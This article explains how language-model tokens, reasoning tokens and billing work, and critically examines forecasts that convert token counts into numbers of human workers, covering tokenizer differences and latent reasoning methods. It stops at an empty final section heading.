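# Reasoning tokens and token counts as a measure of AI work

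## What tokens are and why AI output is counted in them

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces as one step. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and behind the software agents that write code and carry out office tasks. The companies that run these models meter tokens, charge for them and publish totals of them, so the token has become the usual unit for measuring how much AI is in use. Some forecasters also convert token totals into numbers of human workers. Whether that conversion is sound depends on what the totals include, and they include a good deal of text that no person ever reads.

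### From text to tokens and back

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens, taken from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!" (tiktoken is OpenAI's tokenizer software), which becomes six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The common words stay whole and include the space before them, while the rare word breaks into three fragments that mean nothing by themselves. The model receives the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0 instead of the letters or words.

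OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in ordinary English. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* lists the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695 tokens. The ratio is a rule of thumb and varies by language. Tokenizers also differ between models, so the same paragraph can have several correct token counts.

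The model also generates text in tokens. It uses the sequence so far to compute how likely each token on its list is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's programming agent, describes the sequence as growing by exactly one token per step. An answer of 400 tokens therefore takes 400 steps. The tokenizer then uses its list to turn the numbers back into text.

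### Reasoning tokens

Each new token depends on everything already in the sequence, so a model can build on its own intermediate text. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, a model can produce "408" straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Writing out steps like these before the answer is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer are called reasoning tokens.

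OpenAI turned this into a separate, hidden stage with its o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison called reasoning tokens the most interesting new feature of the launch. Developers could not see these tokens in the response but paid for them as output. OpenAI suggested setting aside about 25,000 tokens for reasoning and warned that a request could take several minutes.

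Two years later the arrangement is standard. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, most providers return the reasoning text, but some, including OpenAI's o-series, do not. Developers can no longer switch reasoning off in some of the newest models. For example, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the reasoning effort to "none".

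### What appears on the bill

Providers sort tokens into categories and price them separately. Input tokens are everything that goes into the model with a request, including the user's question, instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Cached input tokens are the part of that input that the provider processed in an earlier request and can reuse, so it charges less for them. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including both the visible answer and the reasoning tokens.

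Reasoning tokens can far outnumber the tokens in the answer. The forum post *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* describes a model that spends 3,000 reasoning tokens on a 300-token reply, for which OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens. In August 2026, *OpenAI*, from the price tracker ChangeRadar, listed GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens. At that rate the reply would cost about ten cents, nine of them for text the user never sees. A ratio of ten to one is not extreme, since OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

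### Effort settings, token budgets and agents

Developers can influence these numbers with an effort setting, which makes a model reason more or less before it answers. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", although not every model offers every level. On Anthropic's models, the setting also changes the length of the visible text and the number of tool calls. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a company's token total depends partly on the default its supplier chose.

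The effort setting influences how much a model reasons, but the amount also depends on the request. At the same setting, a simple factual question may get no reasoning at all, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, while a hard debugging task leads to a lot of it.

A token budget, by contrast, is the largest number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, meaning one run at one task. The simplest kind is a hard cap on a single request, covering reasoning and answer together. That works for a chatbot's reply but not for an agent, which is a model that works through a task over many turns by calling tools. In each turn, the agent generates some reasoning and then a structured command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and feeds the result back as new input, and the model runs again. Each turn is a new request with its own cap, so, as Anthropic's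 *Adaptive thinking* points out, the cap does not limit how many tokens the whole job uses. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a newer control that covers the full loop by putting a running countdown of the remaining tokens in the model's context, so that the agent can wrap up before they run out.

Agents also change what a token total consists of, because the history of the job goes back into the model at every turn. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 20 turns. In each turn it generates 500 tokens and gets 1,500 tokens of tool results back, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. The first request contains 10,000 input tokens, the second 12,000, and the twentieth 48,000. Together the 20 requests contain 580,000 input tokens, for a job in which the model generated 10,000. If the provider caches everything that repeats, the bill at GPT-5.5's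 August prices looks like this:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 48,000 | $5.00 | $0.24 |
| Cached input | 532,000 | $0.50 | $0.27 |
| Output, reasoning included | 10,000 | $30.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 590,000 | | $0.81 |

Output is the largest item on the bill even though it makes up less than 2% of the tokens, while cached input makes up 90% of the tokens and a third of the cost. From the total of 590,000 tokens alone, a reader can infer very little about how much the agent wrote and nothing about whether it finished the job.

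### Why everyone counts tokens

Tokens are an attractive unit mostly for practical reasons. A provider has to count them to charge for them, and its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) returns the count with every response. Counts can be added across users, products and months without anyone judging what the tokens were for, so a poem, a tax question and a failed attempt to fix a bug all go into the same total. Counting tasks would be much harder, because someone would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and whether the result was any good.

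Google regularly publishes such totals. In his *I/O 2026* keynote, the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption and gave the latest total. Two of the earlier totals come from Google's *Q3 earnings call*.

| Date | Tokens a month across Google's products and services |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion |
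| July 2025 | 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion |

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. By the three-quarters-of-a-word rule, 3.2 quadrillion tokens would be nearly 300,000 English words a month for every person on Earth. People plainly do not read that much model output. Google's phrase is tokens "processed", which on its ordinary meaning takes in what the models read as well as what they generate, and Pichai gave no split between the two. Much of the total is presumably web pages, documents, code and agents' histories going in, along with reasoning that stays hidden. (Some of it need not be text at all, since models also turn images into tokens.)

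Google's other regular figure covers only its model APIs. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That is about 46 trillion a day, or 1.4 quadrillion in a 30-day month. The investor Tunguz quotes Google's description of an earlier figure in this series as direct API use by customers, which would leave out the Gemini app and Google Search. The 1.4 quadrillion doesn't mean that usage has fallen by half from the 3.2 quadrillion, because the two numbers cover different things. In May 2026, when Pichai gave both figures, the API rate of 19 billion a minute was about a quarter of the overall total.

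Google's internal developer tools also processed more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March, according to Pichai. The published figures for outside customers count how many passed a threshold. Nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the preceding year, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Microsoft expected more than 250 of its customers to pass the same mark in a year, according to a figure cited by Tunguz. These counts cannot give a total, because a customer that processed just over a trillion tokens counts the same as one that processed a hundred trillion.

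### Resources, activity and work

Pichai described tokens in the keynote as "many representing a problem being solved". That phrase runs together three quantities which need separate names.

Resources are the chip time, electricity and money that a computation consumes. Token counts come closest to measuring these, but the fit is loose even within one model. In the agent's bill above, an output token costs sixty times as much as a cached one. Activity is what the system does with the resources, such as answering requests, calling tools and writing text. Work is the part of the activity that achieves something a person wanted, such as fixing a bug or producing a correct proof.

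The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that Google's 2025 total mostly reflected computing effort, and that token consumption was growing faster than actual use. Google's figures for the following year support this only in part. From May 2025 to May 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, while Google's overall token total grew almost sevenfold. But daily requests in the app also grew more than sevenfold. The comparison is rough, since the app is only one of the products in the total, but it suggests that token counts can follow activity fairly closely for a while. Neither the token total nor the request count measures how many requests ended in a correct or useful answer.

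A model can use many tokens without producing any useful work. OpenAI warns developers that a model may reach its token limit while it is still reasoning, before it has produced any visible text. The customer then pays for the input and the reasoning but receives nothing. The provider's total counts those tokens the same as tokens that led to a correct answer. Some requests also generate several candidate answers and return only one, and the total includes the discarded candidates. A model that reaches the same correct answer with a tenth of the reasoning does the same work but adds far less to the total. OpenAI advises customers choosing between models to run representative tasks and compare the total tokens and cost each model needs to complete them.

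## How token counts are turned into numbers of human workers

The models of 2030 do not exist yet, so a forecaster who wants to know how much labour they could supply cannot test them on tasks. The forecaster can instead use projections of chip production and computing costs to estimate how many tokens they could generate. Text-rate conversion divides that number by the rate at which a person thinks or writes, also in tokens, to get a number of human workers. Three well-known forecasts use some version of this method, each with a different human rate.

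### Three forecasts and their human rates

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) predicts how fast and how numerous language models will be in 2030, and compares their speed with a human's. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. Steinhardt also cites a researcher named Korba, who put "elliptic" thought, which runs in flashes of words, at 380 words a minute, and the same thought spelled out in full sentences at about 4,200. He used 380 as the human speed because most of the figures lie between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute.

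He then worked out how many tokens a company could generate with the computing power it had used to train a model, since it would still have the chips afterwards. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and generating one token with it takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The same computing power would therefore generate roughly 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need about 3,400 years to produce that many. For 2030, Steinhardt projected training runs with 33,000 times GPT-3's computing power. Bigger models also need more computing power per token, so the number of tokens a company could generate grows only with the square root of the training computing power, or about 180-fold. After allowing for GPT-3's inefficient size and a possible shortage of training data, he estimated 1.8 million years of work, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million.

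A "year" in this calculation is a full calendar year, and the figure of 3,400 is correct only if the person thinks for all 525,600 minutes of it. Someone with a job works perhaps 2,000 hours a year. Measured in working years of that length, the 1.8 million becomes about 7.9 million.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, estimated how many automated AI researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumed tens of millions of chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, cost three cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens and the chips would generate roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives about 167 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this up to 200 million, then halved it to leave chips free for experiments, which left 100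 million "human-researcher-equivalents" working day and night.

He calls 100 tokens a minute a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and supports it only by suggesting that readers consider their internal monologue. He acknowledges that future models will use more tokens to reason, but says the estimate already accounts for this. It is hard to see how, because if a model needs many tokens to do what a person does in a minute, the forecaster should count many tokens per human minute, and 100 is less than half the rate at which people talk.

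The third forecast is AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that the leading company will end 2027 with about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each running at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean equates that speed with 500 words a second, which implies a human rate of 10 words a second, or about 800 tokens a minute.

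| Forecast | Human rate, tokens a minute | Machine output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt | 500 | What a 2030 model's training compute could generate | 1.8 million years of nonstop work |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 | About 1 trillion tokens an hour | 100 million researchers, after halving |
| Dean | About 800 (implied) | 1 million copies at 500 words a second | 50 million people, if one multiplies copies by speed |

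Dean keeps the number of copies and their speed separate, and the projections for 2027 show why multiplying them would mislead. Between the first and last quarters, the research models go from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second to 600,000 copies at 430, so total output rises less than fourfold. Over the same period, Dean projects that AI's speed-up of research will grow from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Nearly all of that growth has to come from something other than the number of tokens, chiefly better models.

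### A worked example

Suppose a fleet of chips generates a trillion (10¹²) tokens a day. Using Aschenbrenner's human rate and an eight-hour day, one person thinks 100 × 60 × 8 = 48,000 tokens a day. Then:

10¹² ÷ 48,000 ≈ 20.8 million workers

Dean estimates that OpenAI was already generating about a trillion tokens a day for its customers in 2024, which by the formula is the work of nearly 21 million people. Dean also estimates that OpenAI's own staff each used about 800,000 tokens a day that year to help with their research. By the formula, each employee had nearly 17 full-time assistants, yet Dean describes the automation of research at that point as minimal.

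Swapping in a different human rate changes the answer a great deal:

| Human rate | Tokens a minute | Workers per trillion tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner's estimate | 100 | 20.8 million |
| Ordinary speech | 213 | 9.8 million |
| Steinhardt's estimate | 500 | 4.2 million |
| Dean's implied rate | 800 | 2.6 million |
| Thought spelled out in full sentences | 5,600 | 0.37 million |

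If the human is assumed to work 24 hours a day, as in Steinhardt's calculation, every figure in the last column falls by two-thirds.

The division makes sense only if four things are true:

- Human thought has a rate in tokens.
- Tokens are interchangeable between models, so a trillion from one model are worth a trillion from any other.
- Each token does a fixed amount of work, whether it is the tenth in an answer or the ten-thousandth.
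- Work adds up linearly, so a million copies running for an hour achieve as much as one copy running for a million hours.

There are reasons to doubt all of these premises. Tokenizers and models differ, extra reasoning sometimes adds nothing to an answer, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks a millionfold increase in research effort might speed up progress only about tenfold. But the other premises depend on the one about human thought, because converting a token count into a number of workers requires a human rate to divide it by.

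### Does human thought have a token rate?

Like speech aloud, inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people report, has a rate, at least when it comes in full sentences. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to make up sentences both aloud and in their heads. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, which the researchers attributed to the time it takes to move the mouth. The participants timed themselves, so the exact gap is uncertain, but counting experiments also suggest that the two rates are similar. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in silence, and they got further when silent in only one of three experiments.

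Korba's larger figure, 4,200 words a minute, counts the words it would take to write out thoughts that went by in only a few, so it is evidently not the speed at which people talk to themselves. *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychology, describes a proposal that inner speech shifts between a condensed and an expanded form, depending on a person's mental and emotional state. On that view, 380 and 4,200 words a minute measure the same thinking in its condensed and expanded forms. A forecaster has to pick one, and the choice changes the number of workers elevenfold.

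Thinking is also not the same as inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan cite evidence that some adults experience inner speech almost constantly and others not at all. They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse on a test of verbal working memory and had more trouble judging rhymes, but the amount of inner speech made no difference to how well people switched between tasks. If thinking consisted of inner speech, people with little of it should have done worse at task switching too.

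This also makes the internal monologue a poor source for a number. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who has studied inner experience for 50 years, says in Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* that nearly everybody believes they have inner speech all the time, and that people are "ignorant about their own inner experience".

The amount of information people handle per second is a measure that does not depend on introspection. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects nearly a century of such measurements. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. A record-holder at memorising playing cards took in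 the order of a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so that is 226 bits, or about 18 a second. The rate is 10 bits a second for a top player of StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, 5 for memorising binary digits, and 28 to 45 for reading English. The paper's overall estimate for human behaviour is about 10 bits a second.

These figures give the forecasters' rates some support. A token of about four characters carries about four bits, so 10 bits a second corresponds to 150 tokens a minute, not far from Aschenbrenner's 100. Zheng and Meister list activities that run from about 5 to 50 bits a second, or 75 to 750 tokens a minute. Steinhardt's rate falls inside that range and Dean's is just above it.

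But the bits measure something narrower than thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only information that changes the outcome of the task. For typists, that includes which key they press, but not how hard they press it or what they think in between. A model's reasoning tokens are likewise an intermediate step, so Zheng and Meister's method would count only the model's reply. Text-rate conversion instead compares everything the model generates with the small part of a person's mental activity that shows up in behaviour.

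The human rate depends on where in the person one measures it, so measuring internal activity doesn't fix the comparison with tokens. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a single neuron in the cortex transmits around 10, the same as the whole person's behaviour.

The activities on the list also have a clear criterion for a correct answer, and most of them are fast. Zheng and Meister leave out others, such as dancing and dreaming, because an information rate for them would be hard to define. Much paid work is slow and hard to score. Suppose a researcher spends 1,000 hours on a 10,000-word paper, which is about 13,300 tokens, or one token every four and a half minutes. At this rate, a trillion tokens a day equals the output of more than nine billion researchers, which is more than the world's population. This calculation is mistaken because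 it compares finished human text with raw machine text. But the formula does not specify which human text to count, and each choice gives a different number of workers.

An older warning about this kind of measurement appears in the review *Information Theory and Cognition*, which recalls that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was uneasy about its arbitrary use in other fields. Information theory deals with the whole range of messages a sender might have chosen, whereas someone studying thought cares about the particular message. For example, a string of random letters carries more bits per character than a correct proof.

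### What a unit of work must satisfy

A forecaster could pick a human rate by convention, as engineers once picked a figure for the power of a horse. That would work if the token were a sound unit of machine work. It would have to mean the same thing whichever model produced it, be additive, and stay stable over time.

Tokens from different models do not represent equal amounts of work. When Steinhardt timed various models as they counted upwards from 1, GPT-4 generated 493 tokens a minute, about one person's worth at his conversion rate. Pythia-70m, a tiny openly available model, generated 31,809 on a single chip. Converting by text rate would make GPT-4 worth one person and Pythia-70m worth 64. Steinhardt used the timings only to compare speeds and warned that speed does not guarantee quality, but a direct conversion from tokens to workers ignores quality.

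The total number of tokens generated by many copies of a model is an unreliable measure of how much work they do. Ten copies that all make the same mistake generate ten times as many tokens as one copy but achieve no more. The total also depends on how the operator runs a given set of chips. By Steinhardt's estimate, an operator who runs fewer copies, each 25 times faster, gets only a fifth as many tokens overall. The faster copies may well achieve more, though, on work in which every step depends on the one before.

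Steinhardt also expected the amount of work a token represents to change. Tokenizers and vocabulary would change, he noted, and the models of 2023 were wordy, so each of their words accomplished less than a person's, although developers could train them to be more concise. He suspected that the ratio of four tokens to three words was off, and that 3:2 or 2:1 might be more realistic. At 2:1, the human rate rises to 760 tokens a minute, and the estimate of 1.8 million years falls by a third without any change in what the models can do.

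Token counts resemble an older measure in computing, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which manufacturers used to rate processors. Instructions are easy to count, but they differ in how much they accomplish. One processor may multiply two numbers in a single instruction, while a simpler one needs a long series of additions. The simpler processor can therefore score higher on MIPS and still finish the job later. MIPS works well enough for comparing two processors that share an instruction set and run the same program, but is unreliable otherwise.

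Forecasters have also compared machines with people by counting operations per second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering predictions of human-level AI on this basis. *Artificial Stupidity* gives an estimate that replicating all human functions would take about 100 million MIPS, based on a comparison with the computing that robots need to find edges in images. It also gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's upper limit for the brain, 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is a thousand times higher. Both figures describe the hardware that a human-level machine might need. A computer with that hardware could spend all its operations on a badly written weather simulation, so capacity alone doesn't make it equivalent to a person. Text-rate conversion counts tokens instead of operations. Tokens are closer to something a person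 might recognise as thinking, which probably makes it easier to miss that a measure of capacity is being treated as a measure of work.

Lines of code are the other precedent, and perhaps the closer one, because code is also written text. A programmer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has improved the program, but a manager counting lines would record minus 450 lines of work. A task that takes three lines in one programming language may also take thirty in another. Line counts can still help someone estimate the size of a project from similar ones by the same team. Token counts can support about the same kind of estimate, but little more, when the model, settings and kind of task all stay the same.

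### When a rough number is enough

In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner says that the exact numbers matter only for showing that the idea is plausible. He compares the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading AI company with a hundred million automated researchers, more than 100,000 times as many. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be a million, and the argument that research would speed up would be largely unchanged. Steinhardt similarly says of speed that comparisons with people are informative mainly when the gap is large.

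This defence is reasonable and mostly supports Aschenbrenner's claim. But it depends on the models being able to do the job, which dividing token counts cannot establish. The division gives a positive number of workers for any model, even a tiny one that counts upwards from 1. Aschenbrenner argues separately that models could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and only then estimates how many could run at once. Without that first argument, the figure of 100 million measures only how many tokens the chips could produce.

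The defence also requires the errors to be smaller than the gap, and the errors multiply. The three forecasters' human rates differ by a factor of eight, and the choice between an eight-hour and a twenty-four-hour day adds another factor of three. If a model also needed 50 times as many tokens as the assumed human rate allows for the same work, the combined error could reach a factor of 1,200. That is still smaller than a gap of 100,000, but it is too large for a forecast of how many jobs AI will displace in the next few years, which has to distinguish 2.6 million workers from 20.8 million. Some questions don't require the conversion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* asks how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce, and tokens are a sensible unit for a question about the supply of computing.

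Changes in the number of tokens used per task affect forecasts of growth more than forecasts of size. A conversion error of the same factor every year would cancel out when comparing one year with the next. But if models start to use ten times as many tokens on the same tasks, the measured workforce grows tenfold even though the amount of work hasn't changed. Aschenbrenner's estimate has the same weakness because it assumes that the price of a token from a leading model stays roughly constant as models improve. If each piece of research came to need ten times as much reasoning at that price, the same chips would support 10 million researchers instead of 100 million.

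## Why tokens from different models are not the same unit

Text-rate conversion gives every token the same credit, whichever model generated it. But models do not all use the same tokenizer, so the same text can have different token counts for two models before either has done any work on it.

### One passage, two counts

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the model's system prompt (the standing instructions Anthropic gives it) through the old and new tokenizers. The old one produced 5,039 tokens and the new one 7,335, or 46% more for the same text. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, the prompt equals about 50 minutes of human thought by the old count and 73 by the new.

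Anthropic had told customers that the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, but that they should expect 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison's passage fell outside that range, while the count for a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* examined real traffic on OpenRouter, which records both the provider's token count and its own count for every request. OpenRouter's own count treats four ordinary characters as one token for every model. Among users who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, Anthropic's count rose by 32 to 45% relative to OpenRouter's.

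Anthropic kept the new tokenizer for later models such as Claude Fable 5. According to its migration guide, the same text becomes roughly 30% more tokens than it did with models before Opus 4.7. A forecaster who converted the company's token total into workers through 2026 would therefore have recorded roughly 30% more workers as customers changed models, even if those customers sent and received the same text as before.

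The gap between companies is larger. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 sentences of English news under seven current tokenizers. Six of them, including those of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens. The tokenizer that Anthropic's newest models share produced 84,000, or nearly 60% more. Serval, who was also developing a tokenizer for French, recommends comparing providers' prices per document because a token doesn't cover the same amount of text at every company.

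Translating a text also changes its token count. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts for about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer produced about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. A tokenizer's list of tokens comes from a sample of text, and strings that are common in the sample get their own tokens. English dominates most samples, so "you" is a single token, while one of the Shan words for "you" is split into nine.

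Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps, but the languages that need extra tokens differ from one tokenizer to another. In Serval's tests, Hindi took 1.34 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 times as many with that of Alibaba's Qwen3. Chinese took 5% fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer and 40% more with that of the French company Mistral. Correcting for these differences would therefore require a separate factor for each pair of language and tokenizer, and the published totals do not break usage down by either.

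### Computation per token

Tokens also differ in how much computation they take. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and to generate a token it multiplies each parameter it uses by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes about two operations per parameter. The model also has to look back over the text so far, which it does through a mechanism called attention, and this part grows with the length of the text. For a model of the standard design,

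operations per token ≈ 2*N* + 4*LdC*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use, *L* the number of layers in the model, *d* the width of each layer (how many numbers represent a token inside it) and *C* the number of tokens already in the context. The factor of four comes from two steps, comparing the new token with each earlier one and then mixing in information from it, each of which takes a multiplication and an addition.

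Many large models now send each token through only a few of their parts, so the number of parameters in use can be far smaller than the number in the model. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes two such models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates about 37 billion per token, while Kimi K2 has a trillion and activates about 32 billion. The table compares them with two small models and GPT-3, which uses all its parameters for every token. The table excludes attention.

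| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Operations per token | Tokens for the computation of one GPT-3 token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 70 million | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 2,500 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 × 10⁹ | 44 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

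Suppose a company has enough computing power to generate a trillion tokens a day with GPT-3. Aschenbrenner's rate turns that into 20.8 million workers. If the company switched to Qwen3-4B, the same number of operations would yield 44 trillion tokens and about 910 million workers. (The real ratio would differ somewhat, since speed also depends on how fast the chips can fetch parameters from memory.)

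Even within one model, attention makes later tokens take more computation than earlier ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, so every token already in the context adds about 4.7 million operations to the next one. After 1,000 tokens, that adds about 1% to the 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations each token otherwise takes. GPT-3 could not handle texts much longer than 2,000 tokens, but in a model of the same shape that could, attention would take more operations than everything else combined after about 74,000 tokens. If an agent using that model had a history that grew from 10,000 to 48,000 tokens during a job, a token in the last turn would take about 45% more operations than one in the first. Newer designs reduce this extra computation, for example by restricting some layers to nearby text, so the increase is probably smaller in current models.

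### Which tokens belong in the total

Even with one model and one tokenizer, the total depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a user asks a hard mathematics question, and the software runs eight attempts in parallel, each 20,000 tokens long. It then returns the answer most attempts agree on, which takes 500 tokens to write out.

| What the count includes | Tokens | Human time at 100 tokens a minute |
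| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer the user sees | 500 | 5 minutes |
| One attempt that reached that answer | 20,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| All eight attempts | 160,000 | 26 hours 40 minutes |

All three counts are defensible. The first counts the tokens the user received, the second counts those one successful run needed, and the third counts those the chips generated. The eight attempts run in parallel, so the user waits no longer than for a single attempt.

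The same problem arises when an agent hands parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. Suppose an agent generates 4,000 tokens and starts four subagents, each of which generates 6,000 tokens and returns a 500-token summary. The main agent's transcript shows its 4,000 tokens of output and 2,000 tokens of summaries, but the whole job generated 28,000. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost. In Anthropic's tests at the higher effort settings, Fable 5.2 sometimes started subagents to review its work, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. Comparing only the main transcripts of the two versions would miss that difference.

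Some generated tokens never appear in a transcript. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks the guesses together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. If the small model guesses five tokens and the large model keeps three, the other two don't appear in the finished text. The technique doesn't change the text, so a provider can switch it on without changing its customers' token counts.

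Providers can also remove tokens from a conversation's history. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to a model that cannot read its reasoning, Anthropic's API drops that reasoning and does not charge for it as input. If the conversation had stayed with Fable 5.2, some of the same reasoning could have been counted again as input on later turns.

### Reasoning without words

A model chooses each token using its hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it computes at every step. In ordinary written reasoning, the model adds only the chosen token to the sequence. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called Coconut that skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. The researchers call each state passed on this way a continuous thought. They found signs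 that a continuous thought, which doesn't have to correspond to one word, can represent several possible next steps at once.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on problems with written solutions, replacing the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. The problems included GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. They compared the resulting model with versions of GPT-2 that reasoned in writing or answered directly.

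| Method | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

On GSM8k, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering directly. It was less accurate than written reasoning but used a third as many tokens. The ProsQA result is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts, although it looks more impressive. A version with the same staged training but no continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, so most of the ProsQA gain evidently came from the training.

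Token counts depend on what researchers choose to include. Hao and colleagues report 8.2 tokens for Coconut on GSM8k, counting 2.2 for the answer and six for continuous thoughts, which have no corresponding text. They report 2.2 tokens for the model with pause tokens, which are special markers that give it extra steps of computation. That count leaves out the pause tokens, although there were as many of them as there were continuous thoughts. If the researchers had also left out continuous thoughts, Coconut would have had the same token count as a model that answers directly, with twice its accuracy.

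A second approach changes the amount of computation inside each step. Hao and colleagues cite work on looped transformers, which pass a token through the same layers several times, and a 2025 paper by Geiping and others that proposes a "recurrent depth" design for the same purpose. If a model runs half of its layers once and the other half eight times, it does 4.5 times as much computation per token as it would in a single pass, but its output is the same length. An operator could change the number of loops, and the token count would not reflect it.

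Most of the published evidence for Coconut comes from small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-2 and on newer models of about one billion and four billion parameters. Today's token totals therefore probably contain little reasoning of this kind. If companies adopted it widely, forecasts for 2030 could be wrong, because token output could fall while the models did more work.

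### Dots in place of reasoning

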